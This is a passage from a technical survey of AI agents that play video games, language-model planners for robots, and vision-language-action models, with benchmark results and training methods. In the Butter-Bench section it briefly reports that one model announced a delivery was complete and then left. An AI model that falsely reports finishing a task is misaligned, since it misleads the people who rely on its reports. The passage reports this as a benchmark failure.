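Game-TARS also played games from a browser-game website that were not in its training data. Its best score from at least five runs was compared with the best score from at least four people who had never played the games. It did better than the people in a jumping game and a flying game, and roughly kept up with them in most of the comparison. However, taking the best of several runs hides inconsistency, and the test software paused each game while the model computed its next move, which it did not do for the people. In Doom, also absent from training, Game-TARS beat GPT-5,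 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps tested.

In the most informative result, adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised Game-TARS's success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding general image data and non-game agent records raised it to 72%. Gato, by contrast, had played Atari worse than a version of itself trained on Atari alone. The cause of this difference is uncertain, because Game-TARS was larger, began with a capable vision-language model, and used one set of controls for all its games. The larger mixture also meant more training overall, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result is good evidence that experience in one virtual world can help in another.

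### Playing without a pause button

Magne and colleagues froze the game's clock while NitroGen computed, as ByteDance did in its browser games. ZETA, which Lu and colleagues released in November 2026, mostly plays Grand Theft Auto V in real time. Its commands reach a real Xbox console through a small circuit board that acts as a controller.

ZETA divides the work between two models. The fast one, called the Policy, makes five decisions a second. Each frame determines the controls for the period from 200 to 400 milliseconds after it was captured, and the previous command stays in effect while the model computes. The team trained the Policy with the same delay, so it learned to steer for where the car was about to be. Running the Policy fast enough required eight high-end graphics processors for each game. A slower model, called the Brain, keeps track of the mission's goal and what has already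 happened. The tests used Kimi K3 as the Brain.

The team trained the Policy on about 4,000 hours of people playing Grand Theft Auto V. ZETA succeeded in 66.0% of attempts on 47 segments of ten missions, and completed 80.9% of the segments at least once in five tries. Given one try at each of 394 segments covering 69 missions, it completed 60.7%. A version of the agent completed 20 of the 47 segments with the method for discounting repeated actions, which the team shares with ByteDance, but only 2 without it.

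Lu and colleagues also gave a gamepad to GPT-6.2 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. It completed 36% of the 47 segments when the game kept running and 74% when the game paused for it to reason. With the pauses, it did better than ZETA, despite not having had ZETA's training. Its knowledge and visual perception were largely sufficient for these missions, but it was too slow to play as well in real time. That matters for robots because the physical world doesn't pause while they reason.

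The comparison is limited to one game and one general model, which chose its inputs a full second at a time. The game also pauses for ZETA whenever the Brain reconsiders the current goal, and ZETA had trained on this game. The team presents ZETA's play in Grand Theft Auto VI as a sign of generalization, but has shown it only in live streams, without success rates.

ZETA's failures will be familiar to roboticists. A small error put the agent in an unusual position, and its corrections did not get it back on course. In one chase on foot, the agent lost its target among the buses in a depot while adjusting its position. In another attempt, it kept hitting the barriers of an elevated road until time ran out.

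### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

An agent trained on hundreds of commercial games has learned many of their conventions, such as health bars and inventory menus. Most of that knowledge does not help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on ARC-AGI-3, reports that each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid and that the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are reserved for official tests and competitions.

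The score measures efficiency. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a completed level earns roughly

(human actions / agent actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. If they need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the agent scores 25%. If it needs 200, it scores 1%. A very low total can therefore mean that an agent fails levels, or that it blunders through them.

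*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in an early trial with a few games, a small network that learned by trial and error, scored 12.58%. On the full test in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation found that people could solve every game, while the leading language models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both runs used the same model, so the difference of almost 30 points came from the software around it.

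Even the lower score is a remarkable change in eight months. It shows that a model can work out an unfamiliar world within a single session, which SIMA 2's comparison with first-time players did not test. It also weakens the view that current AI can only repeat what it has practised. But the games give every player a clear, complete picture, and the grid stays the same until the player moves. The score is based on the number of actions and ignores how long the model takes over each one.

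### Physical tasks as software

An agent that can use a computer can in principle use a robot, if the robot's camera image appears in a window and its controls appear as buttons. For this reason, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, compare robotics with computer use. Two years earlier, they recall, computer-use agents could hardly click on the right spot and relied on separate models to find it. Now one general model writes code, solves mathematics problems and clicks accurately. They expect a single general model to replace specialized robot controllers in the same way.

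Researchers built four programs and had the same agent, based on Google's Gemini Flash models, operate all of them in research competitions. It placed first at marking the part of a 3D scan that a person would touch to perform an action, second at outlining moving objects in video, third at finding a destination by talking with a guide, and sixth at following directions through a building.

These placings show that skill with software extends to seeing and navigating in space. They provide less support for the claim about robots. Two of the four tasks don't involve travelling to a destination, and in both the agent relied on specialized models inside the software to draw the outlines. In the building, a keystroke moved the camera directly, so the agent had no legs or wheels to control. It succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the target, which it did 87.3% of the time.

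In an experiment closer to manipulation, Aggarwal and Welleck trained an ordinary vision-language model with nine billion weights to write robot movements as plain text, and compared it with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot model. Both learned from the same 1,000 demonstrations of two simulated arms handling a gift box. The ordinary model succeeded in 56% of new trials and π0.5 in 59%. This suggests that a general model can control movement without special machinery for producing it, at least with two arms in simulation. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that a humanoid has many more motors, and that writing a command for each one as text would be slow.

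### What a virtual world supplies that a kitchen does not

All of these agents benefited from conditions that a robot lacks. A program can reset a virtual world automatically. DeepMind's Minecraft test had fifty tasks with fifteen starting arrangements each, and a program could set up all 750 situations. In a real kitchen, somebody has to wash the cup and put it back before a robot can try again. Software can also run many copies of a game at once, so an agent can gather months of experience in a day. Doing the same with robots means buying more of them, and each one costs as much as the first.

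Failure also does less harm in a virtual world. SIMA 2 could learn from its poor attempts in ASKA because a Viking who dies in the game can start again, and ZETA's crashes damaged no real cars. A robot that explores as freely will break things and may damage itself.

A game's software holds the true position of every object, so feedback can be exact, but commercial games seldom make this information available. DeepMind had to detect success from messages on the screen or have five people judge each video, and Magne and colleagues also relied on human judges. The advantage over a real kitchen is therefore largest in research simulators. Games also don't always repeat exactly. When the NitroGen team replayed a person's recorded inputs from the same starting point, games with continuous controls visibly diverged after about a minute because tiny differences accumulated.

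The largest difference between virtual worlds and the physical one is contact. Google DeepMind's announcement of its agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), presents navigation and tool use as building blocks for future robots. Navigation may well carry over, since it depends heavily on recognizing places and choosing a direction. Tool use is less likely to, because games simplify contact with objects. To pick up a cup, the player typically stands near it and presses a key, and the game's code attaches the cup to the character's hand. The cup has no weight to misjudge and no wet surface to make it slip unless a programmer has added them, so an agent can master hundreds of games without having to control how hard it grips.

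## Language models as robot planners, and the gap between plan and movement

In most video games, a player picks up a cup by pressing one key, and the game's code produces the movement. Roboticists can give a language model similar commands by training a library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge", and letting the model choose among them by name. Choosing and ordering steps described in words is called semantic planning. The model can do this without any data on joints or motors because separate controllers produce the movements. Researchers can also score the plan and the movement separately, which makes the physical lag easier to measure.

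### SayCan: what would help and what can be done

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented the first clear solution, a Google system called SayCan, which ran on a wheeled robot with one arm.

Each of the robot's skills had a short description. The researchers didn't let the language model write its plan freely. They had it compute how probable each description was as the next step. A second network, the value function, estimated from the robot's current observation how likely each skill was to succeed at that moment. The robot then carried out the skill *k* with the highest product:

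k* = argmaxₖ p(cₖ | s, ℓₖ) · p(ℓₖ | i)

Here *i* is the instruction, ℓₖ the description of skill *k*, *s* the current state, and cₖ the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill brings the robot no closer to its goal. The chance of progress is then proportional to the chance that the skill is the right step times the chance that it works.

Suppose somebody asks for something to clean up a spill. There is no sponge in view, but there is an apple within reach. With invented numbers, three of the skills might score as follows:

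| Skill | Useful (language model) | Possible (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge as the most useful step, but the robot can't do that yet, so it looks for one first. SayCan adds "find a sponge" to the text and recalculates all the scores. With the sponge in view, picking it up might score 0.80 for usefulness and 0.85 for feasibility, and their product, 0.68, would be the highest score. The process repeats until the highest-scoring step is "done".

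The value function was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its estimate of future reward is also an estimate of the probability of success. Without the value function, the share of correct plans in a mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions and had people judge the plans and the results separately. In the mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the planning rate fell three percentage points to 81%, while the completion rate fell fourteen points to 60%. The robot completed roughly nine out of ten correct plans in the mock kitchen and three out of four in the real one.

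SayCan did much worse with drawers, completing only 33% of the 21 drawer tasks even though it planned all of them correctly. A better language model did not close the gap between planning and execution. When the researchers replaced an older model, FLAN, with the larger PaLM, correct plans in the mock kitchen rose from 70% to 84% and completions from 61% to 74%, so the gap stayed at nine or ten points.

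### Feedback, code and images

SayCan had no explicit way to register that a skill had failed. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the prompt still listed it as picked up. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added a sentence to the prompt after each skill stating whether it had worked, and sometimes a list of the objects in view. The language model could then try again or change the plan. In one demonstration, a person told the model that a block was too heavy to lift, and it proposed finding a lighter one.

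In 120 kitchen trials, including some in which people deliberately made the robot's skills fail, this feedback raised the success rate from SayCan's 30.8% to 60.4%. The gain was largest where people interfered, but retrying also helped with ordinary failures. A person supplied the lists of objects, so the system was not fully autonomous. Its developers also acknowledged that the low-level controllers limit what the robot can achieve, however well the language model reasons.

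A planner that chooses from a list of named skills is also limited to skills somebody has already trained. If told to "move the coke can a bit to the right", it might write "pick up coke can, move a bit right, place coke can", which works only if there is a trained skill for moving things a bit to the right. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a short Python program instead. The program closes the gripper on the can, looks up the gripper's position, adds 0.1 metres to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. Programs can also contain loops, such as one that pushes a block five centimetres at a time until it passes a bowl.

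Code let the model fill in quantities that the instruction left vague. But people still had to supply the functions that detect objects and move the gripper. In the coke can program, the command to close the gripper has no setting for how hard to squeeze.

The language models in these systems received no images. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) combined PaLM with an image encoder so that the model could take pictures directly in its prompt, much as today's assistants do. The researchers tested it on planning how to grasp and stack simulated objects, with only 320 training examples for each of two tasks. A version trained only on data from that robot succeeded about 32% of the time, while a version trained on a broad mixture, of which only 8.9% was robot data, reached 74%. SayCan reached 36% even with perfect information about which actions were possible, because that information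 doesn't show which moves will get in the way later.

PaLM-E's output was still text. In one experiment with real blocks, the model issued an instruction once a second, and a separate policy turned these instructions into movement commands five times a second. Driess and colleagues described successful long tasks in the real kitchen but gave no success rate for them.

All four systems are now outdated, although current planners combine most of their elements. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026) compare the usual arrangement to a coding agent. A vision-language model takes in camera images, calls a tool such as an object detector or a movement skill, and uses the result to decide what to call next.

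### What "open the fridge" leaves out

"Open the fridge" is an adequate step in a plan, but it doesn't specify the movement, including where to grip the handle and how firmly. The door turns on a hinge, so the hand has to follow an arc. A robot that pulls in a straight line will strain against the hinge or lose its grip. The rubber seal resists at first and then releases suddenly, so a robot that keeps pulling just as hard will fling the door open and can knock items off its shelves.

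A planner can add more words to its instructions, but they soon become too imprecise to guide movement. "Pull harder" doesn't specify a force, and by the time a slow model has written its next instruction, the seal may have given way. People can leave out these details when they instruct each other because the listener already has the physical skill to fill them in.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a low-level action as one that a robot can execute directly, and a high-level action as a sequence of low-level ones. For example, a low-level action for an arm can be a list of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in angle, and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. In one of the household tests, the model picks each step from a list of 171 to 298 named actions. In the manipulation test, each position number has 100 possible values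 and each angle has 120, so there are about 3.5 trillion possible commands at every step. Many neighbouring commands work equally well, so this comparison overstates the difference in difficulty. However, the seven numbers don't include force, so the commands don't specify how hard to pull.

The gap between plan and movement remains when models write code to control robots. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck in this approach. Code consists of discrete symbols, whereas movement is continuous, partly random, and dependent on contact, calibration and the robot's shape.

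### Plans and movements, side by side

EmbodiedBench has 1,128 simulated tasks in four sets. Two sets, ALFRED and Habitat, require household plans made of high-level actions. The other two require low-level actions, either to walk through rooms or to control an arm. In May 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, tested eight newer and older models on the same four sets, with and without access to a collection of more than 100 tools for perception, memory, planning and control. The best success rates were:

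| Set | Original test, 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household plans (ALFRED) | 64% | 82% | 92% |
| Household plans (Habitat) | 68% | 67% | 77% |
| Navigation | 58% | 62% | 85% |
| Manipulation | 29% | 38% | 42% |

Small changes between the two years mean little, because GPT-4o scored 56% on ALFRED in the first year and 48% in the second. The tools had a clearer effect, adding an average of 36 points in navigation and 31 in ALFRED across the eight models, but only 7 in manipulation.

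The household scores also somewhat overstate the planners' ability. When Yang and colleagues removed the images, GPT-4o's navigation score fell from 57.7% to 17.4%, but its household scores barely changed, so a model could evidently do most of the household planning from text alone. The models did badly at manipulation even though they received extra help, including boxes drawn around the objects and estimates of their positions.

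The newest models perform better but still have this gap between planning and movement. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten of them on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and 41.8% of the manipulation tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.1% and 44.0%, and Anthropic's Fable scored 63.7% and 24.7%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the exception, with the best manipulation score, 47.8%, and a planning score of only 48.4%.

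Nobody matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty, so the size of the gap depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose. But the better planner isn't always better at manipulation, since Opus 5.5 beat Astra at manipulation despite planning much less well. Some attempts also went wrong after a good start, when agents moved the gripper precisely but didn't grasp the object, aimed for the outer fixture instead of the basin, or stopped before the task was complete. In the cup and sink example, any of these errors would mean failure even if the plan was sensible.

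### A planner on wheels

Simulated household tests leave out much of what makes a real home confusing. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) therefore put language models in charge of a real robot, but chose one simple enough to need no skilled controller. It was a wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner, which the model controlled with commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take photo" and "navigate to". To deliver butter, the robot had to find the packages by the door, work out which one contained butter, take it to a person, and wait until the person had picked it up.

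Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or layout beforehand, averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. These scores are from October 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Each model attempted each task only five times.

The robot had no hands, so none of the failures involved grip. When a person had moved away from the place marked on the map, the human operators always noticed and asked where the person was, but no model ever did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and returned to its charger six seconds later. When asked to split a long route into short stages, models repeatedly chose points in a straight line without accounting for walls. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag but turned too far in both directions while trying to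 get a better view, then said "I'm lost!" and gave up.

The problems in 2025 went beyond movement. Plans that looked sound in a simulator also depended on noticing people, reading a map, and tracking the robot's location. Some models tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. It is easy to tell a model about one such limit, but nobody can list every limit of a complicated body in advance.

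Sharrock and colleagues nevertheless think that movement limited the robots companies were demonstrating more than planning did. They take Figure's use of a planner with only seven billion weights as a sign that a smarter one would not yet have helped much with unloading dishwashers or folding clothes. But a small model also responds faster, so Figure's choice is not conclusive evidence.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

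Language models can also write the software that runs robots. In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six, and that on the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team had followed bad advice from the internet. Because there was only one team on each side, the result is weak evidence of how much Claude helps.

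In a follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, with no human help except from a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. On four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes, and its code for the whole exercise was about a tenth as long as that of the team with Claude.

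It then failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but without enough control to bring it back. A person steering by hand notices that the ball has rolled off course, relates the error to the last push, and adjusts the next one. This repeated correction is called closed-loop control, and nobody on the original teams programmed it well enough either. A researcher with more robotics experience later did, and Ilie and colleagues expect current models could too with more time and supporting software.

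The failure therefore seems to reflect the task's difficulty, and there is no evidence of a fixed limit. However, the dog's own software moved its legs, so the experiment did not test whether Claude could create the low-level control that walking requires.

### Should one model do both?

Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping planning and movement in separate models, although combining them is an obvious remedy for the failures that occur between the two. In a single network, they point out, engineers can't easily tell which ability caused a failure, can't transfer one ability to another robot, and risk damaging one skill while improving another. A separate planner also leaves a written record that people can inspect, and in some systems a person can correct the robot aloud. But their own results show the limit of this approach, since tools helped least with manipulation. A planner can't get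 good movement from a tool if nobody has built one that moves well.

Liu and colleagues also keep the controllers separate, but use the same planner for different robots. Their method, Robo-MOPD, begins with two specialist planners, one for a simulated arm at a table and one for a simulated mobile robot in a kitchen. The two robots have different cameras and tools. A third model with nine billion weights attempts tasks in both settings, and the specialist for that setting scores every token the model writes:

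A = ln p_specialist(token) − ln p_student(token)

If the student gives a coordinate a 40% probability and the specialist gives it only 2%, the score is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3, and training makes that coordinate less likely. Scoring the coordinate itself is more useful than recording only that the attempt failed, because one misplaced coordinate can ruin a long task that was otherwise correct. A cap keeps extreme scores from dominating.

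The combined planner succeeded in 72.9% of the table tasks and 44.8% of the kitchen tasks, compared with 71.0% and 42.8% for the specialists. Differences of two points could easily be chance, but even a tie means that one planner can replace two. The controllers did not change during this training. The system succeeded in 37.5% of the multi-step kitchen tasks that the controller had encountered in its own pretraining, and in 16.2% of those it had not. The second group may be harder, but we would also expect this gap if the planner chose the right steps and the controller could not perform unfamiliar movements.

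NVIDIA argues for combining more tasks in one model, because a chain of models is slow and an error in one spreads to the next. Its Vesta (2026), built on an eight-billion-weight vision-language model from Alibaba, locates objects, navigates, reasons about a scene and plans, tasks that developers often assign to separate models. In a simulated navigation test, Vesta succeeded in 55.5% of attempts, about the same as a specialist model's 55.4%.

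Vesta does not produce arm movements, although NVIDIA calls it unified. In tests with two real arms, Vesta wrote the next subtask in words, and a separate controller, GR00T N1.6, carried it out. Adding Vesta raised average success by 38.3% over the controller alone, on tasks such as putting a given number of fruits in a bowl. GR00T N1.6 has no memory, so it could not keep count by itself. The gain is good evidence that a planner with memory helps a real robot, but the tests did not show whether planning and movement belong in the same network.

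The better argument for merging the planner and the controller is that words leave out details that matter for movement. PaLM-E took in images directly but still instructed the robot through text. A model that also outputs the movement would not have to reduce its plan to a phrase like "open the fridge", so details of the handle and the door could affect the motion directly. Vision-language-action models work this way, though some still contain a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that moves the robot. A merged model still has to learn the physical skill from somewhere, including how a sticking door seal feels and what to do when it gives way.

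## How vision-language-action models turn images and words into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually make one by training a vision-language model (VLM) further on recordings of robots at work. The output is the hard part because a VLM picks one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, while an arm needs smooth commands for all its joints, often fifty times a second.

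### One control cycle

Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot at the counter to put the cup in the sink. The robot's controller is π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's inputs as two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current joint angles, none of which measures touch.

A VLM with three billion weights processes the images and the instruction as an ordinary assistant would, but instead of writing an answer, it passes its internal vectors to the action expert, a smaller network with 300 million weights that also takes in the joint angles. The action expert outputs an **action chunk**, a short sequence of future commands predicted together. In π0, a chunk contains 50 commands and covers one second of movement at 50 commands a second. Two arms with grippers need 14 numbers per command, so their chunk contains 700 numbers.

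A much simpler program turns each command into motor effort. In *π0.7*, which describes a successor to π0, Ai, Amin and colleagues use a proportional-derivative controller, which compares the commanded position with the actual one and pushes in proportion to the gap, with a correction for speed that limits overshooting. The neural network therefore never specifies a force. If a sticking fridge door holds the arm back, the gap widens and the controller pushes harder. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 actions in a chunk, then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

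### RT-2: movements as tokens

The first VLAs had no action expert. Before them, Google had trained RT-1, a small transformer that controlled a wheeled robot with one arm (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, *RT-1*, 2022). It had 35 million weights and learned from about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 tasks, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Collecting them took 17 months and 13 robots in an office kitchen. The next model, RT-2, kept RT-1's way of encoding actions but replaced the small network with VLMs of up to 55 billion weights (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, *RT-2*, 2023).

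RT-2 expresses each action as eight whole numbers. The first can end the attempt, and the other seven control the hand and gripper, much like the arm commands in EmbodiedBench. Like Gato, RT-2 divides the range of each movement into equal bins, in this case 256. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide. In one example, RT-2 responds to the instruction "I'm hungry" by planning to pick up a chocolate bar, then outputs the action 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. If zero movement lies in the middle of the range, the six numbers after the first represent modest shifts and turns of the hand.

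The VLM predicts these numbers the same way it predicts text, so the researchers did not have to add anything to the network. One of their two VLMs already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, and in the other they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens. They also kept ordinary questions about web images in the training data, which helped RT-2 handle unfamiliar situations better than training on robot data alone.

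On tasks from its training, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded roughly twice as often. On instructions that relied on ideas absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to the person with glasses, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. Size alone can't explain these gains, because a version with five billion weights and no web pretraining performed very poorly.

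Brohan and colleagues report that web pretraining did not give the robot any new movements, and they suspect this is because their demonstrations covered too few skills. RT-2 could choose a rock as an improvised hammer because it had learned something about rocks and hammers and had been trained to pick things up. Its tests covered picking up, moving, knocking over and standing up objects, and using drawers, but not hammering.

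RT-2 was also slow. The largest version ran on remote servers and produced one to three actions a second, while the version with five billion weights produced about five. These speeds are enough to move an apple across a table but far too slow to fold a shirt in the air.

### Why averaging fails

A network can also output movements as continuous numbers. The simplest way to train it is to penalise the squared distance between its output and the demonstrator's movement. But the output that minimises this penalty is the average of the demonstrations, and averaging several good movements can produce a bad one.

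Suppose a bottle stands between the hand and the cup. In half the demonstrations the hand passes 10 centimetres to the left of the bottle, and in the other half it passes 10 centimetres to the right. A network that always predicts "left" is correct half the time and 20 centimetres off the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A network that predicts the middle is always 10 centimetres off, so its average squared error is 100. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the middle path, which makes the hand knock over the bottle.

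*Diffusion Policy* (2023) says robots are known to have difficulty learning from demonstrations that solve the same task in distinct ways, and *Hyper-DP3* (2026) warns that averaging those solutions can produce unsafe movements. RT-2's bins avoid this problem because the model can give a 50% probability to a bin on the left and 50% to one on the right, then pick one. *Diffusion Policy* can also pick one solution, but it uses continuous numbers instead of bins. It adapts a technique from image generators, refining random commands into a movement the way they refine random noise into a picture.

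### Flow matching

π0 uses a close relative of this technique called **flow matching**. In training, the researchers take a chunk *A* from a demonstration and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

A(τ) = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As τ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, at a constant velocity of A − ε. The network *v* receives the mixture and the robot's observation *o*, and training minimises the squared error in its estimate of that velocity:

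L = E[ ‖ v(A(τ), o, τ) − (A − ε) ‖² ]

The E stands for the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. (The paper prints the target as ε − A, but that sign would send its own procedure for generating movements backwards.)

To generate a movement, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the estimated velocity in ten steps:

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o, τ)

This loss is also a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but of velocities, and only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current mixture. As the noise fades, fewer demonstrations remain plausible.

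In the bottle example, −1 stands for the route on the left and +1 for the route on the right. If the noise is 0.3, the first four steps of a perfectly trained network bring it down to 0.21, toward the bottle at 0, because a mixture that is mostly noise contains little information about which route it came from. After that, the slight lean to the right becomes stronger evidence for that route, and the remaining six steps take the value to 1.00. Noise of −0.3 would end at −1.00, so the two routes remain separate and the random starting noise determines which one the robot takes.

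The ten steps take less computation than ten runs of the whole model would, because the VLM processes the images and the instruction once per chunk and only the small action expert runs ten times.

### Action chunks and compressed tokens

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) popularized chunks with a system of two cheap robot arms. The chunks were meant to limit the accumulation of errors. A robot that chooses a command fifty times a second makes 500 choices in ten seconds, and each small error moves it slightly further from anything in the demonstrations. With chunks of 50 actions, it makes only ten choices. The arms learned tasks such as opening a small condiment cup and slotting in a battery with 80 to 90% success from ten minutes of demonstrations. A chunk also keeps the robot on one route, whereas a policy that chose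 again at every step might start to the left of the bottle and then swerve right.

Chunks are a problem for models that write actions as tokens. With RT-2's bins, one second of shirt folding takes 700 tokens. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found a second problem in *FAST* when they trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four points. The model did well when the curve was sampled coarsely, but with very fine sampling it repeated the first value, because neighbouring tokens were nearly identical. ByteDance had the same problem with players who hold down one key.

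FAST compresses the movement before the model learns it. It describes each joint's path over one second as a sum of cosine waves, as the JPEG format does with the pixels of a photograph. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so after rounding, most of the numbers for fast waves are zero. A method from text processing then merges common combinations of numbers into single tokens. The model predicts the slow waves first, which fixes the overall shape of the movement before the details. For one second of movement, the savings are:

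| Recordings | Commands per second | Numbers per command | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, a public dataset | 5 | 7 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, a public dataset | 15 | 7 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 20 | 7 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts with two arms | 50 | 14 | 700 | 53 |

With FAST, the number of tokens depends mainly on how complicated the movement is. Models trained with FAST learned to clear tables and fold shirts, while models trained with plain bins made no progress on either task. A version of π0 with FAST tokens matched the original using a fifth of the training computation, and in one set of tests it followed instructions more closely.

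The token version was slower at run time. It took about 750 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, compared with 100 for flow matching, because every token required a pass through the two-billion-weight language model. π0.7 therefore uses FAST tokens to train its VLM and a flow-matching expert to produce the movements. The expert's errors don't alter the VLM's weights. Other developers have replaced FAST's fixed waves with compression learned from data, and *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several such schemes.

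### Bridging the delay

Even 100 milliseconds matters to a moving arm. At 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so a delay of 240 milliseconds costs

240 / 20 = 12 steps.

By the time a new chunk is ready, its first twelve actions are out of date. A hand moving at half a metre per second has travelled 12 centimetres since the cameras took the pictures. Larger models tend to make the delay worse. *OpenVLA* (2024) presented an open model with seven billion weights, and even a version optimised for speed had a delay of 321 milliseconds. *ScaleVLA* (2026) tests models with up to 552 billion weights, more than 160 times as many as π0.

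A robot can stop its arm while the model computes the next chunk of movements, but the pauses waste time and make the motion unlike the demonstrations. It can also keep moving and switch to the new chunk when it arrives. But if the old chunk was taking the hand over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, the arm will jerk. Averaging the two chunks would steer the hand toward the obstacle.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) proposed **real-time chunking**, in which the model starts on the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. With a delay of twelve steps, the twelve commands the robot will execute in the meantime are already set, so the software fixes the start of the new chunk to those values. Flow matching then fills in the other 38 actions so that they continue the movement, much as an image editor fills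 in a missing part of a photograph. Where the two chunks overlap beyond the first twelve steps, the method also pulls the new actions toward the old ones, less strongly at later steps. The robot thus tends to stay on its route but can change it in response to new images.

The researchers tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, in 480 trials that took 28 hours of robot time. They also added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. The delays did not make real-time chunking less efficient, but a robot that paused between chunks became steadily less efficient as the delay grew. Averaging made the arms shake so violently that their protective stop shut them down. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in final success when the task was to light a candle with a match, which allowed no second try.

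The computation that keeps chunks consistent also adds to the delay. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved this work into training in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. They gave the network the correct first few actions of a chunk, randomly varying how many, and trained it to produce the rest. The delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds, with similar success at building boxes and making espresso. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 this way for delays of up to twelve steps, which gives the figure of 240 milliseconds.

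Real-time chunking smooths a robot's movement but doesn't make it react faster. If the robot starts a new chunk every 25 steps and each chunk takes 240 milliseconds to compute, the arm can take up to 740 milliseconds to respond to a cup that begins to slip just after the cameras take their pictures, and by then the cup may be on the floor.

### A slow model and a fast one

Robots can react sooner if a small network handles the movement and a large one interprets the scene. Figure used this design for the original Helix, which controls a humanoid's upper body. A VLM with seven billion weights runs seven to nine times a second. It condenses the images, the robot's posture and the instruction into one vector, which goes to a smaller network with 80 million weights. The smaller network issues 200 commands a second for 35 separate movements of the arms, fingers, torso and head, or about 25 commands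 for each update from the VLM.

The controller also receives the camera images directly, so if the cup moves, the controller can adjust the hand before the VLM has processed the change. The vector it works from is still slightly outdated, so Figure trained it with the same lag between the two networks as on the robot. The vector isn't limited to what words can express, but everything the VLM contributes has to fit into it. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of demonstrations and says its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects, but it gives no success rate.

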